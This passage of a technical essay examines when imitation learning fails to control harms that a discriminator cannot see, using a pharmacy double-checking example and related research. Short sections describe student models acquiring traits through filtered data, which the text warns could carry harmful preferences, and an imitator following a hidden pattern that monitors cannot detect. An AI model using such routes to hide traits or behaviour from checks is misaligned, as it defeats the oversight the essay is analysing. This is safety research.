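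Haug and colleagues also prove that if the set of achievable feature vectors has a smooth boundary and the teaching risk is positive, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every nonzero reward that the learner can express. Something similar happens in the pharmacy. The pharmacist checks half of all orders, but a reward for double-checks favours checking everything and a penalty favours checking nothing, so the pharmacist looks suboptimal under both. A designer could take this as a warning that the class lacks something.

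The absence of such a warning proves little. The result does not apply directly when there are finitely many states and actions, because the set of achievable feature vectors then has corners. The pharmacist who double-checks everything looks optimal under a reward for double-checks, but the teaching risk for the harm is still 0.5.

### A row of five cells

Haug and colleagues illustrate the risk with five cells in a row. From left to right, the rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, before rescaling. The agent starts in a random cell and at each step must move one cell left or right. The learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell.

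The best policy goes right as fast as possible and then alternates between the two rightmost cells. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between the two leftmost cells. The starting cell is equally likely to be any of the five, so both policies pass through the middle cell equally often and equally early, and the learner cannot distinguish them. Once both are alternating, the best policy earns 0.75 per step on average and its mirror image earns −0.75.

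In this example, copying a mediocre teacher has a much better worst case than copying the optimal one. Suppose the mediocre teacher goes to the middle cell and then alternates between it and the cell on its right, which earns 0.25 per step in the long run. The only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner is the teacher's mirror image, which earns −0.25. The example doesn't show which matching policy a learner would pick, because that depends on the training method.

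The middle cell has no reward, so the learner sees no part of the true weights and the teaching risk is 1. Over a long run, the theorem bounds the difference at about 1.58 per step in the original units, and the residual method bounds it at 2. The actual difference between the best policy and its mirror image is 1.5. The residual method's bound is larger because it allows for an agent that stays in the rightmost cell, which the rules of movement forbid.

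### Teaching risk and performance in a larger grid

In their 2018 experiments, Haug and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks of four cells. Each block had its own feature and a randomly chosen reward weight. For every number of dimensions from 1 to 100, they drew five random matrices A with that many rows. Each matrix determined a learner's view of the features. The learner used the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to match an optimal policy as closely as that view allowed. They repeated the experiment for three discount factors.

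Learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, which supports using teaching risk to measure what could go wrong. But learners with a fairly high risk often performed well too, with little variation. Haug and colleagues conclude that their theorem's bound is "overly conservative" in general.

Teaching risk falls slowly as the learner sees more dimensions. If a random matrix has no preferred direction, a learner that sees m of the 100 dimensions has a teaching risk of roughly √(1 − m/100), which is about 0.5 at 75 dimensions and about 0.2 at 96. High teaching risks were therefore common in the experiment, but the actual error rarely pointed in the worst unseen direction.

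When the discount factor γ was close to 1, learners did well even at high risk. Haug and colleagues explain that a learner with plenty of time only needs to know of one rewarding place, even a distant one, whereas a learner under heavy discounting must find good cells quickly.

These results are reassuring about total reward on a task with many ways to do well, but they are weaker evidence about a particular harm. The score combined the rewards of 100 blocks, so a learner could neglect a few and still score highly. A harm that occurred in only one block might hardly change the score.

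### Rare and very large harms

"Graceful degradation" means that a small residual causes a small loss. The size of the residual depends on the harm, and for a rare catastrophe it is usually not small.

Suppose one order in 10,000 is for a patient who is allergic to the drug. The assistant can dispense an order or query it with the doctor. Dispensing to an allergic patient causes a harm of 10,000, and no other action causes harm. The pharmacist queries every order for an allergic patient and dispenses the rest. The discriminator class has one feature, "queried", and has no information about allergies.

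Every function in the span gives a dispensed order the same value whether or not the patient is allergic, but the harm is 10,000 if the patient is allergic and 0 if not. The largest residual is therefore at least 5,000, and f = 5,000 − 5,000 × "queried" achieves this. The bound at distance zero is 2 × 5,000 = 10,000 per order. Every assistant satisfies this bound, even one that causes the full harm on every order.

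Adding "allergic" to the features improves the bound only to 5,000, because the class still cannot combine the two features. With the constant included, the teaching risk is again 0.5 for a harm of size 1. The theorem's bound, scaled to a harm of 10,000, is about 7,070 per order.

In the worst case, an assistant queries one order in 10,000, as the pharmacist does, but always picks the order of a patient without an allergy. It matches both features and causes an average harm of 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 per order. The bounds are thousands of times too high because e and D don't account for how rarely allergic patients come in. The teaching-risk bound becomes exact if we replace D with the largest distance between two assistants that look exactly alike to the learner. That distance is 0.0002, which gives 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.0002 = 1.

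The exact figure, a harm of 1 per order, means that every allergic patient receives the drug, which is the worst any assistant could do. Correcting the bound for rarity lowers the number, but the class still gives no protection against this harm.

Other measures of fit can conceal the problem. A function that is always zero predicts the harm correctly on at least 99.99% of orders under any assistant, and its average error is at most 1 on a scale that runs to 10,000. Reporting that the class "explains" nearly all orders would be accurate, but it would not help an allergic patient, because the zero function misses every harmful order.

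Combining the harm with other costs can also conceal it. Suppose the overall reward puts a weight of 0.995 on a feature the learner sees, such as speed of service, and −0.1 on an unseen feature that records the harm. If the two features are separate coordinates, the teaching risk is only 0.1 for the whole reward but 1 for the harm alone. A reader should therefore calculate the residual or the teaching risk for the harm alone, in its own units, rather than rely on a figure for the demonstrator's overall objective.

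## What decides behaviour the discriminator cannot see

A worst-case bound covers every imitator that matches the demonstrator on the class, including the most harmful one. Training produces only one of these imitators, and which one depends on factors outside the discriminator, such as a term that rewards randomness, the policy network's inputs, a second objective, or the initial policy.

In the pharmacy with the features "high-risk" and "double-checked", an assistant that double-checks high-risk orders with probability p matches the pharmacist only if it double-checks low-risk orders with probability 1 − p. The class distance is then zero for every p from 0 to 1, but the share of orders that are high-risk and unchecked is (1 − p)/2. This share is 0% for the pharmacist, where p = 1, and 50% for the reversed assistant, where p = 0.

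### The most random match

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that matching feature counts is ambiguous, because many policies produce the same counts and Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing among them. Their own rule is to take the most random one. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the version that is now standard. Among all policies with the demonstrator's feature expectations, choose the one with the largest causal entropy,

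Σₜ γᵗ · H(Aₜ | Sₜ),

where H(Aₜ | Sₜ) is the randomness of the action at step t once the state is known.

For a matching assistant in the pharmacy, the randomness is the same at every step:

h(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p).

The entropy is largest at p = ½, where it equals log 2 (about 0.69). The maximum entropy assistant therefore double-checks every order with probability one half, which leaves 25% of all orders high-risk and unchecked. The pharmacist always follows her rule, so her policy has zero entropy, and the tie-breaker ranks it last, level with the reversed assistant.

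Gleave and Toyer describe a procedure that finds this policy by learning a reward:

1. Give each feature a weight and treat the weighted sum as a reward.
2. Compute the policy that maximises this reward plus the causal entropy.
3. Lower the weight of any feature that the policy produces too often, raise the weight of any feature that it produces too rarely, and return to step 2.

With a weight θ on "double-checked", step 2 gives an assistant that double-checks each order with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), regardless of the order's risk. At θ = 1 it double-checks 73% of orders, which is too many, so the weight falls until it reaches 0, where the rate is 50% and the learned reward for a double-check is zero. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy term lets the method treat a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. In the pharmacy, the method treats a strict rule as an independent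 50% chance of double-checking each order.

They also justify choosing the most random policy by treating the problem as one of predicting the demonstrator's actions. An adversary picks the true behaviour from everything consistent with the feature counts, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action that occurs. The maximum entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case penalty, which in the pharmacy is 0.69 per order. This is a good argument for forecasting, but it doesn't address harm, because a wrong forecast gets the same penalty whether the order is low-risk or high-risk.

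Using causal entropy also matters for safety. Ordinary entropy, computed over whole trajectories, counts the randomness of the environment as well as that of the actions. If one action has only one possible result and another has two equally likely results, maximising causal entropy gives each action a probability of ½. Maximising ordinary entropy makes all three outcomes equally likely, so the uncertain action gets ⅔. Gleave and Toyer warn that this introduces a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

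When each action has only one possible result, the method gives a trajectory with feature counts f a probability proportional to e^(−w·f), so two trajectories with the same counts are equally likely. Ziebart and his co-authors applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from Pittsburgh taxis, with features such as road type and number of lanes. If drivers avoided a street beside a school at closing time, and another street had the same features, such a model would give both streets the same probability. The guarantee would still hold for any unknown reward the drivers might have that was built from those features.

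An assistant can also reach p = ½ without any entropy term. If its policy network doesn't receive an order's risk, the assistant has to treat both kinds of order alike, so it can match the pharmacist only by double-checking half of each.

### A small bonus for saving time

Now suppose that a high-risk double-check takes six minutes and a low-risk one takes two. The pharmacist spends an average of three minutes per order, and the reversed assistant spends one. The designer trains without an entropy term and minimises

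class distance + b · (minutes per order),

where b is a small penalty on time. For any b above 0 and below 0.5, the best assistant is the reversed one. Skipping a low-risk check as well would save two minutes, but it would increase the class distance by more than the time is worth. So even b = 0.001 moves the share of high-risk unchecked orders to 50%, and the class distance stays at zero.

The size of the bonus hardly matters because the discriminator puts no weight on the difference between the matching assistants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related effect in reward design. In its example, the designer's reward gives a little credit for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. The policy with the highest average reward then stays at the instrumental goal. The paper treats optimisation as a choice among the long-run distributions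 over states that policies can achieve, and shows that slightly changing the reward's direction can select a very different distribution.

### When optimisation makes the omitted attribute worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that leaving some of what a person wants out of an objective can cause arbitrarily large losses when a system optimises the rest. The paper's model describes the world by L attributes, all of which a person wants to increase. A constraint limits what is achievable, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes fewer than L of the attributes and increases with each one it includes. The robot then raises the proxy as far as possible.

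Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score better.

The second theorem shows how far utility can fall when, for every level of utility u, the achievable states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, completely optimising any such proxy brings utility to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u. Lowering the omitted attribute and raising one in the proxy gives a higher score, so the robot's optimum must lie outside that set. Conversely,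 without the assumption, some proxy and some path of optimisation avoid this loss.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, and the proxy contains only the first two. Utility starts at 16. If the system shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero.

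Pure imitation does not meet the theorem's assumption that the objective keeps increasing with the attributes it contains. An imitator that exceeds the demonstrator's feature averages is as far from a match as one that falls short by the same amount. At an exact match, moving resources out of an unseen attribute brings no benefit. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect imitation to push an unseen harm to its worst level. But the objective does not keep the harm low either, and the pressure to increase it returns in three situations.

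One factor is the bonus for saving time, an ordinary proxy that leaves out the harm. Another is a method like Syed and Schapire's, which assumes that more of every feature is better. That method eliminated the harm in the pharmacy when checks took no time. But suppose the assistant has the pharmacist's budget of three minutes per order. It then maximizes the number of double-checks by checking all the low-risk orders, which are quick, and using the remaining time on two thirds of the high-risk ones. It double-checks 83% of orders instead of 50%, but a sixth of all orders are now high-risk and unchecked.

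In the third situation, the imitator is less capable than its demonstrator. Suppose the assistant needs twelve minutes for a high-risk check and has the same budget of three minutes per order. It can still match the pharmacist's overall rate, but only by double-checking at most 40% of high-risk orders and making up the difference with low-risk ones. At least 30% of all orders are then high-risk and unchecked, at a class distance of zero. This happens without a second objective, because the assistant doesn't have enough time to copy the pharmacist's choices and the discriminator can't distinguish them from choices that take less time.

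### Starting from the demonstrations

These examples may be too pessimistic, because designers often start the policy network from behavioural cloning, which copies each recorded action in its full context. A clone of the pharmacist would learn to double-check high-risk orders even though the discriminator cannot test for this. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, whose demonstrations capture behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. It adds that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets.

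How much of the clone survives later training? Some methods penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum for a single decision:

new probability of an action ∝ starting probability · exp(reward / β),

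where β is the weight on staying close. A higher reward multiplies an action's odds, so an action with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

In the pharmacy, the discriminator's reward for a double-check multiplies the odds of checking by the same factor for both kinds of order, so it can change the overall rate of checks but not the ratio between the two odds. An assistant that begins by checking 10% of each kind ends at 50% of each. A clone that begins by checking 99% of high-risk orders and 1% of low-risk orders already matches the pharmacist's overall rate, so it does not change. The time penalty b does change the ratio, because high-risk checks take longer. The table shows the result when the assistant must match the pharmacist's overall rate exactly.

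| Time penalty b, divided by β | High-risk unchecked orders if the start is ½ for every order | The same share if the start is a clone of the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 44% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 49.8% |

Starting at ½ for every order is equivalent to maximum entropy. A small penalty changes the clone's behaviour little, but a large one overrides it completely.

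Reinforcement learning may keep a policy close to where it started even without an explicit KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that when many policies solve a task equally well, training on the policy's own outputs favours those nearest to the starting policy. One of their experiments has the same kind of tie as the pharmacy. A small network classifies handwritten digits, and any digit of the same parity counts as correct, so "2" is a correct answer for an 8. They trained the network either by reinforcement learning on correctness alone or by supervised learning on arbitrarily chosen correct labels, then tested how much it had forgotten of an earlier task, classifying pictures of clothing.

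Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy with less forgetting. Across both methods, the KL divergence from the starting network predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit). In language models the relation was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. Those experiments used a simple reward for success and no KL penalty, and scores on earlier benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task.

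This supports the view that behaviour the reward does not cover tends to stay the same. The support is indirect for adversarial imitation, because the rewards in these experiments were fixed, while a discriminator changes throughout training. The tests also measured general skills, which a model can keep even as a rare harm becomes more common.

The results also complicate the case for cloning, because supervised learning moved the models further from their starting point and made them forget more. If a language model already avoids some harm that the demonstrations never touch on, cloning may copy the demonstrator's unseen habits and erase the model's habit of avoiding that harm.

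### Traits that pass through filtered data

Recent experiments on language models give direct evidence that a student model can copy something nobody can see in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats their procedure. A teacher model with a system prompt saying that it loves owls, for example, continues number sequences. A filter removes any response that refers to owls, and a student that starts as a copy of the same original model trains on the rest. The student can acquire the teacher's preference, although its data contain only numbers.

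*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how much subliminal learning depends on the similarity between teacher and student. It compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal with that of control students trained on neutral numbers. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students exceeded every control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in initial weights and training data order, 19% exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

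Other work agrees that a shared origin matters but disagrees about how much. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect occurs only under low-rank training, which adjusts a model through a small set of added parameters. Tang and her co-authors later produced it by training all the weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the training questions cover many subjects.

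This is fairly strong evidence that imitation transfers more than a filter can detect when a student imitates a copy of itself. The evidence is weak for a human demonstrator, because a person shares no initial weights with the student and the teachers in all these experiments were models. Copying is also desirable only if the demonstrator's unseen behaviour is good, since harmful preferences could transfer in the same way as a fondness for owls.

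A test by Tang and her co-authors suggests that the signal was partly visible. They replaced every number in the Pythia teachers' sequences with a random draw, preserving only how often each number occurred. Students still acquired between 40% and 92% of the original preference, and between 5% and 36% in a second family of models, OLMo. A filter for animal words misses number frequencies, but a discriminator could easily include them. It would then detect that the teacher differs from a neutral model, but not that the difference concerns an animal.

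### Harms that are likely to be outside the class

A discriminator class may have a feature for each relevant fact but no function for their combination, as with unchecked high-risk orders and drug interactions. Suppose an expert recommends drug A to 10% of patients and drug B to another 10%, but never both, because they are dangerous together. If the class has only one feature for each drug, an imitator can match the expert on both features and still recommend both drugs to the same patients. In the worst case, 10% of patients receive both. If the imitator chooses as randomly as possible, the two recommendations are independent and 1% receive both, compared with none under the expert.

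The discriminator does not observe some facts, such as patients' allergies if the pharmacist asks about them at the counter and does not record the answers.

The imitator may also lack the facts that the discriminator cannot see. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which drones film drivers on a motorway. Each driver watches the tail light of the car in front, accelerates when that car is not braking, and always ends up at a good distance. The film doesn't show the tail light. The car in front brakes half the time, so a clone learns to accelerate half the time, at random, and earns half the driver's reward.

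Inverse reinforcement learning does no better in this example. In the recordings, the distance was good whether the driver accelerated or not, so the method rates both actions equally. A policy that always accelerates then also earns half the driver's reward. A discriminator that compared only how often the cars accelerate would find no difference between the driver and the random clone. One that received the distances from real runs of the clone would detect the problem, but a policy that cannot observe the tail light could not correct it. *RAIL* (2026), which studies students with fewer observations than their teachers, calls such a shortfall an "irreducible imitation gap".

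Some differences between an imitator and an expert take too much computation to detect. Suppose an expert selects deliveries for inspection at random. An imitator selects the same proportion but follows a secret pattern, so anyone with the key can predict its choices. A smuggler with the key could avoid every inspection, yet ordinary statistical tests would not detect the pattern.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, prove that for many target distributions, a network of moderate size can generate data that is far from the target, yet no discriminator network of polynomial size and limited slope can detect the difference. Their proof assumes that a certain type of pseudorandom generator exists, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. A network has polynomial size if its size grows no faster than some fixed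 power of the size of the problem.

The theorem shows that such networks exist, which matters for a worst-case guarantee, but not that ordinary training would produce one. An imitator is much more likely to lose a combination of features by accident than to acquire a cryptographic pattern, unless someone deliberately puts the pattern there.

### Reading the classifier

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests having the demonstrator look at what the discriminator has learned. His essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares his proposal for imitating humans with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. In the essay, Hugh is the human demonstrator, Arthur is the reinforcement learning algorithm, and Eva learns the classifier that tells them apart. Abbeel and Ng call this classifier a reward function. Christiano considers both names reasonable, because the classifier should converge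 towards a reward for successful, human-like performance.

He points out that Abbeel and Ng's result requires a linear reward and an Arthur that can optimise any such reward as well as the human. His main example breaks the second requirement with a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which Arthur cannot learn to do. Eva may then learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. An Arthur trained on this rule tries to get stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

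The score is one of the features available to Eva, so the discriminator class can represent it. But once the classifier can tell the two players apart by their stars, it can ignore the score, and a policy trained only on that classifier is not trained to keep the score high. Abbeel and Ng's closest mixture of policies would avoid this problem because it minimises the distance on all features together, but a designer who keeps only the last policy might still run into it.

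Christiano proposes that the human inspect the classifier and then change the demonstrations. With a linear classifier, the human may be able to read the coefficients. Otherwise, the human can play the game and see what makes Eva answer "human", or use tools that analyse the model. In the example, the human stops collecting stars, and Eva trains again on the new demonstrations. The process repeats until the human gets a high score in a way that Arthur can imitate.

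He expects this to be much harder in general, since the human and the AI may move through the game quite differently and a person may struggle to behave like the AI. He suggests, among other things, having the human give an AI-controlled character simple instructions, such as where to move, so that the resulting play contains fewer actions only a human could perform.

Inspecting a classifier shows directly what it responds to, but a harm it cannot detect appears only as something missing. Christiano writes that Abbeel and Ng's method will reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. The pharmacist's rule of never letting a high-risk order go unchecked is not linearly measurable with her two features. If she read the maximum entropy weights, she would find a zero on "double-checked", which ought to surprise her given that rule.

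She could then change her demonstration, as Christiano's human does, by double-checking every order. Only one assistant would then match her, as with the cautious pharmacist considered earlier, so there would be no tie to break. Her average time per order would rise from three minutes to four.

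## Widening the class or constraining the harm directly

Someone who can name the harm has options besides changing the demonstrations. They can add a function to the class, enlarge the whole class, or leave the class unchanged and limit the harm separately. The amount of data these options need can differ by a factor of several thousand.

### Choosing a feature to add

The most direct fix is to make the harm a feature, equal to 1 for a high-risk order without a double-check. Its compatible coefficient is then 1, so a class distance of ε allows at most ε more harm per order. Haug and colleagues note that their teacher could similarly remove all teaching risk in one step by giving the learner the true reward as a feature. They assume this is impossible in practice and that the teacher has to choose features from a fixed list. For instance, if the learner is a car, a new feature may require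 another sensor.

Their method chooses features greedily:

1. For each feature still on the list, compute what the teaching risk would be if the learner had it.
2. Give the learner the feature that leaves the lowest risk.
3. Train the learner to match the teacher's averages on all the features it now has, then go back to step 1.

The teacher needs to know the true reward weights and the learner's current features, but not how the learner trains. Someone concerned about one harm can use that harm's weights instead of the whole reward's, because the method otherwise starts with the features that matter most for overall performance.

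Suppose the pharmacy's learner has only a constant, which gives a teaching risk of 0.87 for the harm. The table shows the risk after adding each of the three features on the list.

| Learner already has | After adding "high-risk" | After adding "double-checked" | After adding "high-risk and checked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constant | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| The constant and "high-risk" | – | 0.50 | 0 |
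| The constant and "double-checked" | 0.50 | – | 0.71 |

"High-risk" and "double-checked" tie in the first round. The risk falls to zero in the second round if the teacher picks "high-risk", but takes three rounds if the teacher picks "double-checked". "High-risk and checked" looks like the worst choice at the start, although no combination of the other two features can express the harm. Greedy selection undervalues features that are useful only together with others, so pairs are also worth trying when the list is short.

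Haug and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid with a few very good cells and a few obstacles. In most of 100 runs, the first feature it chose was for one of the very good cells. The researchers then compared three ways of choosing from 70 random features on a 20-by-20 grid, also over 100 runs. The greedy method did significantly better than random choice and slightly worse than a method that chooses by simulated performance. That method trains a simulated learner with each remaining feature in turn and keeps the feature that gives the best result.

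Choosing ten features from 70 by simulation takes 655 training runs. It also requires knowing the learner's training algorithm, because the algorithm can determine which of several policies with the same feature averages the learner ends up with. It therefore seems reasonable to accept the greedy method's slightly lower performance, although the experiment measured total reward rather than a specific harm.

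### Making the whole class larger

A designer without a good list of features can instead use a richer discriminator class. Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a richer class can represent the true reward with a smaller coefficient but has a larger estimation error.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues tested the trade-off on simulated robot tasks by adding a gradient penalty to the discriminator's training loss. The penalty favours functions whose output changes no faster than their input, which in effect makes the class smaller. The imitator did better with a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1 than with no penalty or a weight of 10. In theory, removing layers from the discriminator should also reduce the estimation error, but they saw no significant effect.

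The result fits the trade-off but is weak evidence for it. Each setting had only three random seeds, and a gradient penalty may also help by making the two networks easier to train.

The penalty that works best for the task can be a poor choice for bounding a particular harm. The function from the earlier dose example rises from 0 at 95 mg to 1 at 100 mg, so its slope is 20 if the discriminator receives doses in units of 100 mg. A penalty strict enough to keep every slope at or below 1 would raise the coefficient to at least 20. A class distance of 0.05 would then give a bound of at least 1, which rules out nothing because the function only ranges from 0 to 1.

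Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, calculate how much data a larger class needs. Their algorithm learns a reward by comparing the imitator with the demonstrations, and learns a model of the environment from the imitator's own runs. They scale rewards so that the total for a run lies between 0 and 1. To bring the class distance down to ε with probability at least 1−δ, it is enough to have a number of demonstrations of order

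V · log(M/δ) / ε² + log(M/δ) / ε.

M is the number of functions needed to closely approximate every reward in the class. V is the largest variance of the demonstrator's total reward under any reward in the class.

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05 and V is ¼, the largest possible value. If we ignore the constants the formula omits, a class with M = 1,000 needs about 1,200 demonstrations, and one with M = 1,000,000 needs about 2,000. Adding a few functions therefore requires few extra demonstrations, but adding many independent features requires many more, because log M grows in proportion to the number of features.

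Adding a single function can still require many more demonstrations if the demonstrator's total varies a lot under it, because V is a maximum over the class. With V = 0, the two classes would need only about 200 and 340 demonstrations.

These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound whose 1/ε² term does not depend on the size of the class. Nobody has yet shown whether better methods could avoid the dependence on class size.

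### Did the smaller class contain the true reward?

The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward, and the formula suggests making the class as small as possible within that limit. Li and colleagues tested smaller classes on a 9-by-9 grid with rewards only in the top-right corner. The learner had one demonstration and a table of rewards, which in different runs had a separate entry for every cell or a shared entry for each block of 2-by-2, 3-by-3 or 4-by-4 cells. It did about as well as behavioural cloning with separate entries, but much better with larger blocks, when it came close to the best possible score.

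It is unclear whether the larger blocks could represent the true reward, because the paper's text gives neither the size of the rewarded area nor the position of the blocks. The area must be larger than one cell. Each run lasted 20 steps and started at least 14 moves from the corner cell, so if only that cell had a reward of 1, no run could have earned more than 7, but the demonstration earned 8. If the area measured 3 by 3, it could be exactly one block in the 3-by-3 table, but the 4-by-4 table could not represent it, because a side of nine cells divides into blocks of 4, 4 and 1.

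The learner in this test also had no discriminator. It gave a reward of 1 for anything it had seen in the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Larger blocks spread each 1 to neighbouring cells, which helps when there is only one demonstration. The result therefore shows that a coarse reward can make better use of scarce data, but it does not test the theorem's assumption. A harm confined to one cell of a 4-by-4 block would be outside the class, with a residual of at least ½.

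Another of their experiments shows that such a loss may not show up in the task score. On a simulated robot task, halving the width of the reward network lowered the score only from 4,170 to 4,110, while reducing the policy network to a quarter of its width lowered it to 705. A designer who looked only at the score would have little reason to keep the larger reward network, even if it were needed to represent some harm.

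### Checking the harm outside the discriminator

Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, leave the features alone and add a separate safety check. The user writes the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about the probability of events over time. One of their requirements limits the probability of entering an unsafe state within 64 steps. The algorithm then works as follows:

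1. Start with a policy that satisfies the limit, however badly it does the task. On a grid, staying in the first cell may be enough.
2. Train a new policy with Abbeel and Ng's method.
3. Run a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of entering an unsafe state from the environment's transition probabilities.
4. If the policy satisfies the limit, add it to the set of safe policies. If not, generate a counterexample, which is a smallest set of paths into unsafe states whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.
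5. Choose new reward weights, train a policy on them and return to step 3.

The new weights w have length at most 1 and make the following as large as possible:

k · w·(μ_E − μ) + (1 − k) · w·(μ′ − μ_C).

μ_E is the demonstrator's feature vector, μ and μ′ are the vectors of safe policies, and μ_C is the average feature vector along a counterexample's paths. The algorithm uses the safe policies and the counterexample that make each part smallest. The first part favours policies like the demonstrator, and the second favours policies unlike the counterexamples. The number k starts at 1, which gives ordinary apprenticeship learning, and falls each time a policy fails the check. After a success, k returns to 1, and the value that worked becomes its new lower limit.

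The algorithm stops when a safe policy comes close enough to the demonstrator, or when k has almost reached its lower limit. In the second case it returns the safe policy closest to the demonstrator. The output always satisfies the requirement because only policies that pass the check enter the safe set. Zhou and Li also prove that the output is at least as close to the demonstrator as the starting policy, but in the worst case it is the starting policy.

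In the pharmacy with two features, the requirement could be that at most one order in a thousand is high-risk and unchecked. Training can start with an assistant that double-checks every order. It then penalises double-checks to move closer to the pharmacist's averages, so the next policy makes none and fails the requirement. The counterexample consists of unchecked high-risk orders, whose feature values are (1, 0). At k = ½, the weights reward double-checks again, and training returns to the first assistant.

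The final policy double-checks every order, so the harm is zero but staff time doubles. The pharmacist's own rule also satisfies the requirement, but no weights on these two features make it the only best policy, so the search does not find it. The checker compensates for the missing feature in safety but not in how closely the assistant imitates the pharmacist.

Zhou and Li tested the method on three tasks. The first was an 8-by-8 grid with unsafe cells. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, and a state is unsafe if the pole leans too far while the cart is too far out. In mountain-car, the agent drives a car up a hill in at most 66 steps and must not speed near the edges. The table gives the calculated probability of entering an unsafe state, followed by the average number of steps when they reported it.

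| Task | No safety requirement | Looser limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 82.6% | 19.0% (limit 20%) | 4.2% (limit 5%) |
| Cart-pole (more steps are better) | 49.1%, 165 steps | 7.2%, 136 steps (limit 10%) | 0.04%, 83 steps (limit 5%) |
| Mountain-car (fewer steps are better) | 69.2%, 54 steps | 47.2%, 55 steps (limit 50%) | 4.9%, never reached the top (limit 20%) |

Every policy trained under a limit met it, but strict limits made the agent much worse at its task.

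The 82.6% for the grid was only partly due to the features. The learner was also imitating a selected set of the demonstrator's runs, all of which avoided unsafe cells. The demonstrator's policy entered an unsafe cell in 24.6% of runs, so about 2,460 of 10,000 randomly sampled demonstrations should have included one, but none did.

The checker's result is only as reliable as its model of the environment. For cart-pole and mountain-car, Zhou and Li built the model from sampled data. They measured the number of steps in 5,000 runs of the real simulator, but calculated the unsafe probabilities from the model. Counting unsafe events in the same 5,000 runs would have checked those probabilities directly.

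### Counting harms instead of matching features

Counting can require far less data than matching features. Suppose again that each unchecked high-risk order costs 1,000 units of money. If the manager accepts an average extra cost of at most one unit per order, the policy can leave at most one extra high-risk order unchecked per thousand orders.

This cost has a coefficient of 2,000 in the class with three features, so the class distance must be at most 1/2,000, or 0.0005. If the assistant matches the recorded averages exactly, the only remaining error is the difference between those averages and the pharmacist's true ones.

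Hoeffding's inequality limits this error. If n independent values lie between 0 and 1, their average differs from the true average by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For three features, the probability that any of them is off by more than t is at most three times as large. Setting 6·exp(−2nt²) equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(120) / (2t²) = 4.79 / (2 × 0.0005²) ≈ 9.6 million orders.

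Alternatively, the manager can run the finished assistant and count unchecked high-risk orders. If their true rate is q, the probability of seeing none in n orders is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if there are none in 3,000 orders, the manager can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, which keeps the cost below one unit per order.

Part of the reduction in sample size comes from measuring the harm itself rather than a difference between two feature averages. For the harm alone, with t = 0.001 and errors bounded in only one direction, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million orders.

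The remaining factor of 500 comes from the rarity of the harm. Hoeffding's inequality covers even values that vary as much as a coin toss, so the number of orders it requires grows with 1/t². A very rare event varies much less, and the number of harm-free orders needed to rule out a rate q grows only with 1/q. The formula of Li and colleagues improves in the same way when V is zero.

The count relies on several assumptions:

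- Someone must recognise every harm. If the reviewer misses half of them, the test needs about 6,000 orders.
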